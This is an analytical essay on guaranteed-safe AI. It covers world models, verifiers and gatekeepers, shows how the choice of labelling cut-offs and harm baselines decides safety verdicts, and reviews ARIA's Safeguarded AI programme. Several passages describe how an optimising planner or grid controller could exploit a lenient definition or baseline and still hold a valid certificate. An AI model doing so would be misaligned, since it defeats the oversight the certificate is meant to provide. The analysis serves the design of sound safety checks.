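# How World Models and Verifiers Interpret Safety Rules in Guaranteed-Safe AI

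## How a world model decides what a safety rule means

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of designs in which an AI system acts only with a quantitative guarantee that its behaviour meets a written safety requirement. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) named the family in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They argue that testing is too weak, because a team can attack a model for months and still miss a fault. Makers of aircraft and nuclear plants have to give positive evidence that failure is rare, and they argue that AI developers should have to do the same above some level of risk or capability.

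Three components produce the guarantee. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. It depends on the world model, since a rule against injuring people requires the model to represent people and injuries. A verifier uses the world model to check whether the system, or a single action, meets the specification, and issues a certificate, which is evidence that others can check. A gatekeeper lets another AI's action through only if the verifier approves it.

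Under Definition 3.1 of the paper, a system is guaranteed safe if a world model, a specification and a verifier together give it a quantitative guarantee and it meets some further conditions. The specification must encode society's risk criteria, ideally chosen through collective deliberation. The verifier must supply a proof, a probability bound or a comparable assurance that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model. The world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, err towards including too much. The definition allows one or more world models and one or more specifications.

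An appendix restates this in symbols. A policy π maps the history of observations and actions to a probability distribution over the next action. A world model m maps a state and an action to a set of probability distributions over the next state and observation. It uses a set because for some matters nobody can defend a single probability, which is called Knightian uncertainty. The specification ψ maps each pair of a policy and a world model to a number between 0 and 1, and the verifier V computes or estimates that number, possibly as a range. A guaranteed-safe system is the bundle ⟨π, m, ψ, V⟩, provided that the verifier's result lies in a permissible set.

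The bundle has no separate entry that defines the words in a safety rule. Suppose ψ is the probability that a person comes to harm. Computing it requires sorting the model's states by whether a person has come to harm. The definition leaves that sorting to ψ or to the choice of what counts as a state. For most states the sorting is obvious. For the rest, whoever designed the sorting has decided what the rule means, perhaps without noticing.

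### From a proposed action to a certificate

In a hypothetical example, a warehouse robot parks pallets near an emergency exit. The site's safety rule allows at most a 1% chance that the exit is "obstructed" in any one shift. The robot's planner proposes parking tonight's pallets along the wall beside the door, and the gatekeeper must approve or reject the plan.

The world model uses the current layout and the plan to forecast one quantity, the clear width left in front of the door. The forecast is a normal distribution with a mean of 110 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm. The spread comes from imprecise parking and people nudging the pallets.

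The verifier then needs a definition of which widths count as obstructed. "Obstructed" is a predicate, a condition that is true or false of a state. A labelling function specifies which predicates hold in which states. In this warehouse, an engineer has written one line for this function, which labels the exit as obstructed when the clear width is under 80 cm. Eighty centimetres is three standard deviations below the mean, and a normally distributed quantity falls that low about 0.13% of the time. That is well under 1%, so the verifier approves the plan.

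The approval comes with a certificate. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, takes the idea from certifying algorithms, which return enough extra information with each answer for a very simple program to confirm it. A powerful but untrusted AI system can then do the hard search for a proof, while people need to trust only the checker, which Dalrymple and colleagues estimate at a few hundred lines of human-written code. The certificates that interest Dalrymple typically take the form "if A holds of the system at one time, then the probability that B holds at a later time lies within a stated range." For the robot, A is the present layout and the plan, B is an obstructed exit, and the range is 0 to 1%.

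Some certificates are weaker than a proof. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10 and want level 8 or above for strong guarantees. A level 8 verifier searches the system's possible behaviour and can bound how much it has left uncovered. A level 9 verifier gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, and level 10 adds a proof short enough for people to read and check. The warehouse sum is short enough to check by hand, so it would qualify for level 10.

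If the check had failed, the robot would have needed a backup policy. Dalrymple provides for one that performs the task less well but satisfies the specification in a wider range of situations. Here, that might mean leaving the pallets in the loading bay.

### A second model of the same doorway

Another contractor models the same warehouse and gets the same forecast, a mean width of 110 cm with a standard deviation of 10 cm. The only difference is that this contractor's engineer wrote the labelling function to count every width under 100 cm as obstructed. Because 100 cm is one standard deviation below the mean, the probability of obstruction is 15.9%, and the verifier rejects the plan.

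Both calculations are correct, and the two models represent every physical fact about the doorway the same way. The probability of obstruction is Φ((t − μ)/σ), where t is the cut-off, μ and σ are the forecast's mean and standard deviation, and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. With the forecast fixed, the engineer's choice of cut-off determines whether the plan is approved, which happens only if the cut-off is below about 86.7 cm.

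The formula depends only on the difference between t and μ, so raising the cut-off by 20 cm has the same effect as forecasting that the pallets will stand 20 cm closer to the door. A manager who sees only the 15.9% cannot tell whether the robot parks badly or "obstructed" is defined broadly.

Yet the two call for different remedies. If a month of measurements gives an average width of 90 cm, the forecast was wrong, and both contractors have to correct it. If the gap measures exactly 92 cm and the safety officer and the warehouse manager still disagree about whether the exit is obstructed, more precise measurement will not settle the disagreement. *Metis AI* (Li, 2026) uses the organisational theorist Karl Weick's terms for these problems. Uncertainty means that information is missing, and equivocality means that people interpret the same information in conflicting ways. The paper also argues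 that AI cannot resolve equivocality and that only people negotiating with one another can. That stronger claim rests on social theory, not experiments, and the distinction is useful without it.

Guaranteed-safe AI can account for uncertainty about a world model by assigning a probability that the model is mistaken. Dalrymple and colleagues give the simple case of a model that is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, which allows at least (1 − ε)ⁿ confidence that a policy proved safe in the model is safe in reality. They also suggest monitors that compare observations with the world model while the system runs and disable the system when the two diverge. Such a monitor would detect a robot parking closer to a doorway than the model predicted, but not a poor choice of 80 cm as the cut-off for "too close", because no observation of the doorway can contradict a cut-off.

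Prediction and classification are not completely separate. Evacuation trials might show how many people a minute get through an 85 cm gap, and the safety officer might change her mind on seeing the figures. People could still disagree about how slow is too slow, which is again a question of classification. A case is not borderline if somebody with authority has already decided it. For example, if a fire code that applies to the building gives a minimum width, a model that uses a different number is wrong about the rule.

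### Vague, ambiguous and open-textured words

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, as quoted by Li, held in 1961 that a general term in a rule has a "core of settled meaning" surrounded by a "penumbra of doubt". In Hart's example, a rule banning vehicles from a park plainly covers a motor car, but people could argue about roller skates and toy cars. An emergency exit with a 20 cm gap is plainly obstructed, and one with a two-metre gap is plainly clear. Widths between 80 and 100 cm lie in the penumbra, at least where no building code settles the question, and the forecast puts the doorway in that range in 15.7% of shifts. A borderline state is one whose facts are known but which competent people could classify either way under the rule.

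A safety rule can be vague or ambiguous. It is vague if it lacks a sharp boundary along some scale, such as the width at which a gap becomes an obstruction. It is ambiguous if it has two or more distinct meanings. "Exit" may mean only the door, or the whole escape route including the corridor behind it, so a plan that fills the corridor with pallets could satisfy the rule under the first meaning. Once someone notices either problem, it is not hard to fix on paper by adding a number for vagueness or a definition for ambiguity, though people may dispute the number or definition chosen.

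Open texture is harder to remove. This is Hart's name for the fact that the wording of general terms cannot settle every future case. Suppose the warehouse buys self-driving pallet trucks that roll away from the door when the fire alarm sounds. The rule doesn't settle whether a truck standing there obstructs the exit, because whoever wrote it never considered such trucks, and specifying distances to the centimetre would not have helped. The rule can be redrafted to cover these trucks, but no redraft can anticipate everything the warehouse might buy later.

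In formal methods, a standard labelling function returns true or false for every state in the model, including states that nobody considered when writing it. An inspector who comes across the self-driving truck can stop and ask for guidance, but the 80 cm definition returns "obstructed" whenever the truck leaves less than 80 cm, and the output doesn't show that the case is new.

Dalrymple and colleagues call "harm" a vague predicate, with edge cases in which people disagree about whether someone was harmed, and they expect the same problem with lying and following instructions. "Harm" also depends on a baseline, the alternative outcome to which one compares the action. But they discuss vagueness only briefly, as part of the difficulty of writing specifications, and most of their remedies are meant to make the formal predicate match the intended concept more closely, though in edge cases there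 may be no single intended concept to match.

### State variables and labels

The choice of world model can limit which states a term covers before anyone defines the term. Dalrymple and colleagues require the model to describe the world finely enough to express the specification, but they add that a more abstract set of states may make a rule easier to write and verify, though it may be less accurate. Both contractors in the warehouse chose a single variable, clear width, which already ruled out several readings of "obstructed". Their models treat a pallet on castors that a child could push aside, or one that stands in the way for forty seconds, the same as a tonne of bricks. They don't register a pallet jack lying flat across the threshold at all, although it would trip the first person out. Adjusting the cut-off can't fix this, because the models don't represent how easily an object moves,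 how long it stays or whether someone could trip over it.

Shallow Review's *Guaranteed-Safe AI*, an outside summary of the field, says the approach "does require that we solve ontology", meaning decide which kinds of things a model should contain. Dalrymple planned a "meta-ontology", a general modelling language in which AI assistants, supervised by human experts in each field, would describe the entities that matter for a given application. This seems right as engineering, since a fixed list of everything in the world would never be finished, but it leaves the choice of variables to whoever models each application.

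Dalrymple writes that modellers can define the labelling function's predicates of states, such as "Injured", in the same language as the world model's dynamics. An extended language for specifications adds probability bounds and counterfactual queries. In the warehouse, the definition of "obstructed" might sit among the equations for parking error, and the specification itself would be one line stating that the probability of Obstructed is at most 0.01. That line is the same in the 80 cm model and the 100 cm model.

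Dalrymple and colleagues claim that one of the main advantages of their approach is that regulators and other outsiders can read a concrete specification and argue about it. But an outsider who reads only the one-line specification can dispute only the 1%. Dalrymple also wants teams of people to audit the world model, where they could find the definition. However, these auditors are mostly looking for bad forecasts, and "width < 0.80" looks like geometry. It is a hidden reading if nobody has recorded it as a decision about the rule.

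### Levels of specification

Who writes the labelling function depends on how the specification is produced. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of producing one on a scale from 0 to 7, by how much safety each would grant if it worked. The right-hand column of the table is an inference from their descriptions and not part of their scale.

| Level | Form of the specification | What fixes the reading of a borderline word |
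|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing explicit |
| 1 | Human judges assess safety by intuition | The judges, case by case |
| 2 | Natural language, which a black-box AI system interprets | The interpreting system |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited, tractable properties | The engineer's definition |
| 4 | Logic at the top level, with neural components for some human concepts | The trained network |
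| 5 | Formal parts that AI writes and people audit | The AI's draft, if the auditors accept it |
| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties | The authors' definitions |
| 7 | A complete encoding of all that humans might want, in all contexts | The encoding, in advance |

At level 4, the top line of the rule is still readable and still requires the probability of Obstructed to be at most 0.01. But Obstructed is now a neural network that takes an image or some other description of the doorway and returns a score, and a score above, say, 0.5 counts as true. The paper describes such components as "learned bindings of certain human concepts to real physical states" and calls them uninterpreted, meaning that nobody has worked out what criterion the network applies.

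Suppose the network learned from ten thousand photographs labelled by warehouse staff. Most would show a door that is plainly blocked or plainly clear, because most doors are. A network that switches at 80 cm and one that switches at 100 cm would then fit the photographs about equally well, and which one training produces may depend on the architecture or on the random numbers at the start. Dalrymple and colleagues report a similar problem in reward learning, where a system infers people's preferences from data. They report that most kinds of data cannot single out one reward function, even in unlimited quantity. If the network reacts to blue pallets because they happened to be in front of the blocked doors in the photographs, testing can expose that error. But testing cannot settle where between 80 and 100 cm the network should switch, because no choice in that range is an error. A verifier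 can still correctly prove a bound, but only on the probability that the network's score passes 0.5.

The case for level 4 is that a network trained on thousands of human judgements may well follow ordinary usage better than any single number. An engineer who writes "width < 0.80", for example, has forgotten the castors and the pallet jack. This is presumably why level 4 ranks above level 3. But the levels are ranked by safety, and ranking them by how easily an outsider can find the interpretation would give a different order. The level 3 definition is written down, so anyone who finds it can object to it. With the neural component, people can object only to its behaviour on the cases they think to test.

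Level 5 puts the line back in writing. But an auditor who receives it in a stack of AI-written definitions has to recognise that it is a choice, and people rarely scrutinise a plausible number. If Hart is right about open texture, nobody can reach level 7, because not all the contexts are available in advance.

The difficulty also varies greatly between applications. Dalrymple and colleagues list tasks that need no elaborate specification, such as a machine that provably refuses a login without the correct credentials, and AI hardware that provably works only within a geographical boundary. These predicates have very few borderline states. There are many more borderline states in their more ambitious examples, which include a household robot that must ensure that no harm comes to humans and a screening system that must reject genetic sequences that "could be used" to produce pathogens.

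### Thresholds and defaults

The warehouse rule contains two numbers. The 1% is a risk tolerance, so it falls under the condition in Definition 3.1 about societal risk criteria and collective deliberation. It is less clear that the condition covers the 80 cm, which looks like a technical parameter, yet the 80 cm affects the outcome far more. Under the 100 cm definition, the site would have to raise the tolerance from 1% to 16% to get the robot's plan approved, and people would surely discuss a change that large.

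Optimisation makes the choice of definition matter more, because a capable planner can make borderline states common where they had been occasional. Dalrymple and colleagues warn of Goodhart's law, under which a measure that tracks a concept well in normal conditions can stop tracking it once a system optimises against the measure. Under the 80 cm definition, a planner that maximises floor space within the verifier's limits can move the pallets inwards until the mean width is about 103.3 cm, where the chance of falling below 80 cm reaches 1%. The width then falls below 100 cm in about 37% of shifts. The stricter engineer would call the exit obstructed in all of those shifts, compared with about one shift in six under the original plan, but the optimised plan would still have a valid certificate.

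The last choice that affects how a rule is interpreted is the verifier's default, which is what it does when it cannot establish whether a plan satisfies or violates the specification. The verifier may run out of time. It may also return a range, as the formal definition allows, and a range such as 0.5% to 3% includes values on both sides of the limit. For some tasks, such cases are unavoidable. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no algorithm can be both sound (blocking every dangerous program) and complete (blocking only dangerous ones), for any non-trivial set of dangers of the kind it considers. The proof concerns arbitrary programs, so it applies to a gatekeeper that has to judge whatever code a general-purpose agent writes, but not to a calculation about pallets. The builder of such a gatekeeper has to choose whether it errs by blocking safe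 programs or by allowing dangerous ones.

Limited sensors lead to the same choice. Suppose the robot's camera gives the same signal, "pallet near door", for every width from 75 to 105 cm. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) proves that when a guard receives only such observations, the most permissive sound guard accepts an observation only if the action is acceptable in every possible world that would produce it. Adding possible worlds never makes this guard accept more observations, and the guard may refuse an action that would have been acceptable in the actual world.

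Most writers on the subject think the gatekeeper should refuse when there is doubt. *AI and World Models* (2026) states the principle as "if anything might be unsafe, don't let it happen", where safe means that the probability of an outcome times its severity stays below a certified level. This is reasonable when the doubt is about facts. When the doubt is about what a word means, refusing by default has the same practical effect as choosing the strict reading, even though nobody chose it. The log records only a failed verification, so a manager who thinks 90 cm is ample has no recorded decision to contest.

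Which definition of "obstructed" is more cautious can depend on the rule. Suppose a second rule lets the robot move employees' belongings if they obstruct the exit. Counting more widths as obstructed then restricts the robot under the parking rule but gives it more freedom under the second rule. Refusing to act also has consequences. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that nobody can safely switch off the controller of a self-driving car while the car is in use, which is why they want a trustworthy backup. Since Definition 3.1 allows a set of specifications, a verifier could also run the check under both cut-offs and report that the results differ.

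### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Guaranteed-safe AI is still mostly a research programme. Part of its public funding comes from the United Kingdom's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which backed a programme called Safeguarded AI with £59 million. The programme's first director, David Dalrymple, published its founding thesis in February 2024. He proposed to demonstrate the gatekeeper in at least one narrow domain, such as electricity grids, supply chains or clinical trials, and hoped to persuade researchers that AI with quantitative guarantees was a practical path. By April 2025, nine teams were working on the applications strand, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). ARIA had also funded many theory projects, which shared the task of defining languages for world models, specifications, neural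 controllers and the certificates that link them, as ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page described it in June 2026.

The programme changed course in November 2025. In the ARIA interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that frontier models had improved faster than he expected and would soon have many of the needed skills by default. He thought it more likely than not that the agency would find no team worth funding for the main phase of the machine-learning strand, so the agency cancelled that phase. Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, later succeeded him as director, and he became technical adviser.

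In *Safeguarded AI*, the second programme thesis (May 2026), Ammann moves the £18 million meant for machine learning to an open-source toolkit for mathematical modelling and proof. She concedes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely, and turns the programme towards making society more resilient. The first applications are in cybersecurity, and ARIA dropped a planned second phase of projects on physical infrastructure.

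The stated reasons for the change are the pace of AI and the prospects for agreement, not the vagueness of words. Still, the change moves the programme, for now, towards properties with fewer borderline cases. For example, whether a piece of software ever writes outside its allotted memory has a definite answer once a model of the machine is fixed. Borderline cases will return if the programme gets as far as Ammann hopes, since she still lists medical devices, transport and energy as later targets. She also expects that, as AI takes over the work of proof, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", and she wants tools that help people audit both.

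Since the May thesis, ARIA has mainly been adding projects. By mid-October 2026, its *Safeguarded AI* page listed eight in cybersecurity, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. A further round, offering £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team, closed on 31 October, with decisions due on 30 November, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* notice. In early December, ARIA was still inviting proposals on a rolling basis, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page. Applicants must provide machine-checked proofs of their software's key security properties "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions", and a separate team then attacks the result. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

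## The meaning of "harm" and the choice of a baseline

Dalrymple and colleagues use "harm" as their main example to explain what a safety specification is. They imagine a rule that an AI system must never do anything that might plausibly cause a human to be harmed, which they say becomes a formal specification once someone formally defines harm and causation. They admit that neither is easy to define. An appendix sketches a definition that they call "an appealing starting point", but they say that putting it into a complex world model would be, "to put it mildly, a challenge".

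The definition of harm comes from *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), by Beckers, Chockler and Halpern. Philosophers had made little progress with the concept. In 2012 Ben Bradley called harm a "Frankensteinian jumble" and proposed replacing it with better-behaved notions. Beckers and colleagues answer that regulators need the word anyway. The European Commission's proposal for an AI Act used "harm" or "harmful" more than 25 times, and an autonomous system has no informal understanding of the word to rely on.

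### The definition, clause by clause

One of their examples is a self-driving car that detects a stationary car ahead on a highway. It is on course to hit that car in 8 seconds, but its driver, Bob, would need up to 10 seconds to take over. The self-driving car steers into the safety fence and injures Bob, though less badly than the collision would have.

A causal model of this event is a list of variables with equations that specify how each depends on the others. The presence of the stationary car is an input to the model. The equations determine whether the self-driving car steers into the fence, whether it hits the obstacle and what happens to Bob. To find out what would have happened otherwise, an analyst overrides one variable and recalculates everything that depends on it.

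Beckers and colleagues add two things to the model. Each outcome gets a utility between 0 and 1, which here is 0 for the collision, 0.5 for the injury from the fence and 1 for no injury. They usually take the utilities from the person affected, but if a parent refuses a child ice cream, they would allow the parent's instead. The model also contains a default utility, *d*, which Dalrymple and colleagues describe as the expected or "normal" utility in the situation. The definition has three clauses:

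- **H1.** The utility of the actual outcome is below *d*.
- **H2.** Taking this action rather than some alternative caused the actual outcome rather than a better one.
- **H3.** The alternative, if the agent had really taken it, would have turned out at least as well for the person.

An action that meets H1 and H2 harms the person. If it also meets H3, it "strictly" harms them.

H2 needs a test of causation. Under the ordinary "but-for" test, an action causes an outcome only if the outcome would have been different without it. Beckers and colleagues think this is too narrow, because another cause might have produced the same outcome. They describe a military drone that mistakenly bombs a refugee camp just before rebels would have attacked the camp and killed everyone in it. The refugees would have died anyway, so under the but-for test the bombing did not harm them, which seems plainly wrong.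 In Halpern's test, the analyst can change the action while holding some other variables at their actual values.

In Bob's case, the analyst supposes that the car didn't steer but holds fixed the fact that it never hit the obstacle. Bob is then uninjured, so steering rather than not steering caused him to be injured rather than uninjured, and H2 holds. If the default is that drivers arrive uninjured (*d* = 1), H1 holds too, and the car harmed Bob. It didn't strictly harm him, because not steering would in fact have led to the collision. The manufacturer can therefore argue that the harm was justified.

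Bob replies that he could have swerved around the obstacle if the car had alerted him. He wants a model with a third option, alerting the driver, which the manufacturer's model leaves out. If the model includes that option and Bob is right about his driving, the car strictly harmed him. Beckers and colleagues claim to have stated the disagreement precisely, but they don't try to settle it.

Someone else could accept the manufacturer's model but set the default at 0.5, arguing that nobody in such an emergency can expect to walk away unhurt. With that default, H1 fails because Bob's outcome, also 0.5, is not below it, so the car did not harm him.

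In their appendix, Dalrymple and colleagues reduce the causal test to the but-for version, though they note that the full definition is more complicated. In the manufacturer's model, the but-for test compares Bob's injury only with the worse collision, so H2 fails and the car counts as not harming him under any default. An engineer who copied the appendix into a verifier would get a different answer than the original definition gives, both for Bob and for the refugees.

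### One set of facts, two defaults

Without a default, any failure to help someone would count as harm. Suppose Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, but few people would say that Batman harmed him. Beckers and colleagues set the default at Robin having no clubs, so H1 fails. They then suppose instead that Batman is a professional golfer, Robin has been his caddy for years, and Batman has bought him clubs at the start of every season. The default now plausibly includes clubs, in which case Batman harms Robin by keeping them.

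Tipping is a similar case. In the United States, where waiters depend on tips, Beckers and colleagues would set the default at receiving a tip, so a customer who leaves none harms the waiter. In European countries where nobody expects a tip, they would set the default at receiving none, so the customer does no harm. The causal structure is the same in both places and the utilities can be too, in which case only the default differs.

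The graded version comes from Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, which they have since expanded. Suppose that an action led to outcome *o*, and that taking it rather than some alternative caused *o* rather than *o′*. The harm relative to that alternative is

max(0, min(*d*, u(*o′*)) − u(*o*)),

where u is the utility. The harm of the action is the largest such figure over all the alternatives. The formula takes the default or the utility of the other outcome, whichever is lower, and subtracts what the person actually got. An agent therefore isn't charged with failing to deliver something that no available action could have delivered.

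Alice's restaurant bill is $100, and the waiter's utility is the tip divided by 100. The custom is to tip 20%, so the default is 0.2, but Alice can tip only in cash and has only $5. Leaving all $5 does no harm, while leaving $1 does a harm of 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04. In a country where nobody expects a tip, the default is 0, so leaving $1 does no harm, even though the bill, Alice's cash and the tip are the same.

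The default can also change which action does less harm. Suppose a doctor can either prescribe medication, which keeps a patient stable (utility 0.5), or operate. Surgery has a 10% chance of killing the patient (utility 0) and otherwise cures them completely (utility 1). The table shows the expected harm of each choice under two defaults.

| | Default 1: full health | Default 0.5: stable on medication |
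|---|---|---|
| Medication | 0.45 | 0 |
| Surgery | 0.05 | 0.05 |

With a default of full health, medication does a harm of 0.5 in the 90% of cases in which surgery would have cured the patient, so its expected harm is 0.45. With the lower default, medication does no harm. Surgery has an expected harm of 0.05 under either default, because the alternative for a patient who dies in surgery was a life valued at 0.5. (For the higher default, Beckers and colleagues give looser figures, which here come to 0.5 for medication and 0.1 for surgery, but the ranking is the same.) A gatekeeper that allowed an expected harm of up to 0.1 would reject medication and approve surgery under the first default, and would approve both under the second. Its decision on medication would change with the default even if everyone agreed about the patient's condition and the surgeon's record.

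*A Causal Analysis of Harm* treats 1 as a reasonable default if the patient regards any departure from normal health as unacceptable, and 0.5 as reasonable if the patient has taken the medication for some time and has got used to it. This is sensible, but "got used to it" has borderline cases of its own. Competent doctors could disagree, for example, about a patient who started the medication two months ago. According to a footnote, the default is really a function from contexts to utilities, and the paper uses a single number for simplicity. A world model that covers many patients would need the whole function. Someone would have to write or train that function, and it would assign a default to the two-month patient even if doctors disagreed.

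The graded version makes part of the vagueness less troublesome. Under H1 alone, an outcome just below the default counts as harm and one exactly at the default doesn't. With the formula, an outcome slightly below the default is only a slight harm. But the formula doesn't help determine where the baseline is.

Adding up harm across uncertain outcomes and many people requires more parameters. *Quantifying Harm* considers a driverless car that can travel at the speed limit or at 80% of it, where the slower speed halves a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal crash. Averaging the harm favours the slower speed. The paper observes that most people prefer the faster car, and it can reproduce their preference with a weighting function that treats a chance of one in two million as zero. That function may describe drivers accurately, but a safety specification that used it would ignore some deaths. The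 paper also adds a penalty to stop a policy from concentrating harm on one neighbourhood or minority. Somebody must list the protected groups in advance and choose the size of the penalty and when it applies.

### Default actions and the meaning of "doing nothing"

A rival definition uses a default action instead of a default utility. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, ask how much better off the person would have been if the agent had taken some default action, written *ā*. The harm done by action *a* in context *x* with outcome *y* is

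h = Σ P(Y under *ā* = *y\** | *a*, *x*, *y*) · max(0, U(*ā*, *x*, *y\**) − U(*a*, *x*, *y*)).

The sum runs over every outcome *y\** that the default action might have produced, given what actually happened. It counts only those in which the person would have been better off.

Richens and colleagues illustrate this with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both leave 80% of patients alive, but Richens and colleagues report that doctors favour Treatment 1. Measured against no treatment, Treatment 1 does no harm, because anyone who dies after it would have died anyway. Treatment 2 harms 10% of patients, because half of the 20% it kills would have recovered without it.

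Richens and colleagues let whoever asks the question choose the default action, which need not be inaction. This choice can change the measured harm even when the patient, the disease and the omission are the same. In one of their cases, clinical guidelines require Treatment 1, but a doctor gives nothing and the patient dies. The default is Treatment 1, which would have cured this patient with probability 0.6, so the formula puts the doctor's harm at 0.6 on a scale where recovery is worth 1 and death 0. In another case, a bystander with no duty of care gives nothing and the patient dies. Here the default is to give nothing, so the harm is 0.

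The two groups have criticised each other's definitions. Beckers and colleagues object to measuring treatments against no treatment, because a hospital that treated nobody would then harm nobody. They use being cured as the default and calculate that Treatment 1 harms 16% of patients and Treatment 2 harms 20%. These figures differ from 0% and 10% partly because of the default, but also because Beckers and colleagues use Halpern's causal test and compare each treatment with every alternative. They also point out that an agent who takes the default action can never do harm. A doctor who follows the guidelines and sets off a rare, severe allergic reaction would therefore count as doing no harm if following the guidelines were the default. Richens and colleagues would choose no treatment as the default here, since the question is about the harm the drug itself does. This gives the right answer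 but requires choosing the baseline case by case.

In return, Richens and colleagues argue that the rival definition finds harm where there is none, and that it is too slow to compute for large models. Beckers and colleagues concede that computing time probably grows exponentially with the number of variables in the worst case, but they expect the models that matter in practice to be small. A model of a single accident under dispute may be small, but that seems less likely for the world models that guaranteed-safe AI needs.

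Comparison with inaction is attractive for AI safety because it separates what the system did from what would have happened anyway. Richens and colleagues imagine an assistant that manages an investment for Alice. If the assistant only tries to reduce variation in her returns, it may cancel a good investment because it cannot distinguish losses it causes from ordinary market movements. An assistant that avoids harm, measured against leaving her money alone, never reduces her expected return.

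Ammann's 2026 thesis for ARIA uses the same kind of baseline. Its example of a specification caps the probability of a harmful outcome relative to a "do-nothing counterfactual". The phrase is fairly clear for some of the uses she has in mind. If an AI system proposes a new clinical trial design, doing nothing presumably means that the trial doesn't go ahead. The phrase is less clear for energy grids. She mentions both balancing a grid and a neural network that controls one, and such a controller is already acting when the gatekeeper has to make its comparison.

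Alice's investment is a small example of the difficulty. She has invested $80 and expects to get back $100 on average, with a standard deviation of $100. Richens and colleagues treat leaving the money invested as the default, so leaving it causes no harm, and cancelling, which returns her $80, causes an expected harm of about $51. If the default were to hold the $80 in cash, cancelling would cause no harm and leaving the money invested would cause an expected harm of about $31. Either default could ordinarily be described as "doing nothing with Alice's money".

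Now take a hypothetical controller that has run a regional grid for three years. One winter evening demand is about to exceed supply, and the controller proposes to cut off 2,000 homes for an hour. The specification allows it to harm at most 100 households relative to doing nothing. Everyone accepts the world model's forecasts, but "doing nothing" could mean at least four things:

- **The controller freezes its current settings.** All 100,000 homes in the region, including these 2,000, then lose power for the evening. Cutting off 2,000 homes for an hour harms none of them by comparison, and the gatekeeper approves.
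- **The controller hands over to the control room.** The human operators start a reserve plant in time and nobody loses power. The proposal harms 2,000 households, and the gatekeeper refuses.
- **The controller carries on as usual.** Its usual programme is what produced the proposal, so the proposal is the default action, and the harm is zero whatever happens to the homes.
- **Nobody ever installed the controller.** The grid company might have kept an old power station that it has since closed. The world model would have to simulate three years of a grid that never existed.

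The original definition by Beckers and colleagues doesn't avoid the problem. If the default is that homes have power and the model lists handing over as an available action, the proposal harms 2,000 households. If the model omits the handover, as the manufacturer omitted alerting Bob, the answer depends on the causal test. Under the but-for version in the framework's appendix, the proposal is compared only with the blackout and doesn't count as harm.

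Freezing the settings is probably the easiest baseline to program, but the worse things would get if the controller froze them, the more it can do before its actions count as harm. A controller that had let its reserves run down in the afternoon would have more freedom in the evening than one that had planned well, and a capable planner might learn to exploit this. Handing over to a competent backup looks like a better baseline for a running system, at least while the control room still has staff who know how to run the grid.

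Observation cannot settle the choice of baseline. As Richens and colleagues explain, nobody can measure both what happened under one action and what would have happened under another, so a counterfactual probability has to come from a causal model. After the evening, the grid company will know how many homes lost power, but it will have no record of what would have happened if the controller had done nothing, in any of the four senses of doing nothing.

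### Leaving the default to context

Beckers and colleagues defend the open default as a feature of their definition, and Richens and colleagues say much the same about choosing the comparison explicitly. The main reason both give is that no fixed rule could give the ordinary answer for both the American and the European waiter, or for both the doctor and the bystander. Beckers and colleagues add that reasonable people disagree about defaults. They think that people who argue over whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by euthanasia may be disagreeing about the default. They would rather represent that disagreement than settle it, so they give no general recipe for choosing a default.

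*Quantifying Harm* cites some psychological evidence that people judge outcomes against a default that varies with context. Rigoli and colleagues told participants whether they were in a low-value or a high-value context, and participants chose differently even though they knew the payoffs and probabilities were identical. A shifting default would explain this, but so would a change in the participants' utilities, which is the explanation Rigoli and colleagues preferred. The experiment is about how people choose, so it can't show which default a hospital or a grid operator ought to use.

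The obvious objection is that such a definition moves the moral decision into a parameter, the default *d*. Whether Batman harms Robin by keeping the clubs depends on whether Robin is entitled to expect them, which is most of what was in dispute. The analyst has to answer that question to choose *d*, and the choice then determines the result. Richens and colleagues let the analyst choose which causal paths to count, and Beckers and colleagues object that this leaves too much freedom "to tailor the results obtained". But a free default gives the analyst comparable freedom. Beckers and colleagues concede in an appendix that anyone applying their framework needs guidelines on reasonable defaults, and that they know of no discussion of the subject. The expanded *Quantifying Harm* still leaves the factors that determine the default for future study.

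They reply that people can argue about a parameter once it is written down. They imagine an AI system that overlooks an operable brain tumour, and the patient dies. The family and the hospital agree that a human would probably have caught it. The family says that the system harmed the patient. The hospital says that using the system was the best policy overall, so the only fair comparison is with outcomes possible under that policy. Writing down the parameter shows that the two sides disagree about the default, which more evidence about the scan would not resolve.

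The expanded paper also applies the idea to a debate about personalised medicine. The statisticians Dawid and Senn defend the standard rule of treating patients if treatment raises the average chance of recovery. Mueller and Pearl want to give extra weight to patients who would die if treated but recover if not. Beckers and colleagues point out that this weighting counts harm only relative to no treatment, so it in effect makes no treatment the default action. A reader who accepted the extra weight on harm might still reject that baseline once aware of it.

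The reply is convincing when the parties know the default, as in the tumour case. It is weaker for a gatekeeper that makes thousands of comparisons a day with a default that varies by context. The owner of a darkened home can't tell from a certificate that bounds the probability of harm at 1% whether "harm" meant being worse off than under frozen settings or than under the control room. If the default came from a trained network, even the engineers might not be able to tell her.

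Ammann wants the people affected by a specification to deliberate over it, for example on acceptable levels of risk and trade-offs between competing preferences. They should also discuss the baseline. In the grid example, even if residents negotiated the limit down from 100 households to 10, the gatekeeper would still approve cutting off 2,000 homes if the baseline were frozen settings.

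## Traffic rules written as logic for automated vehicles

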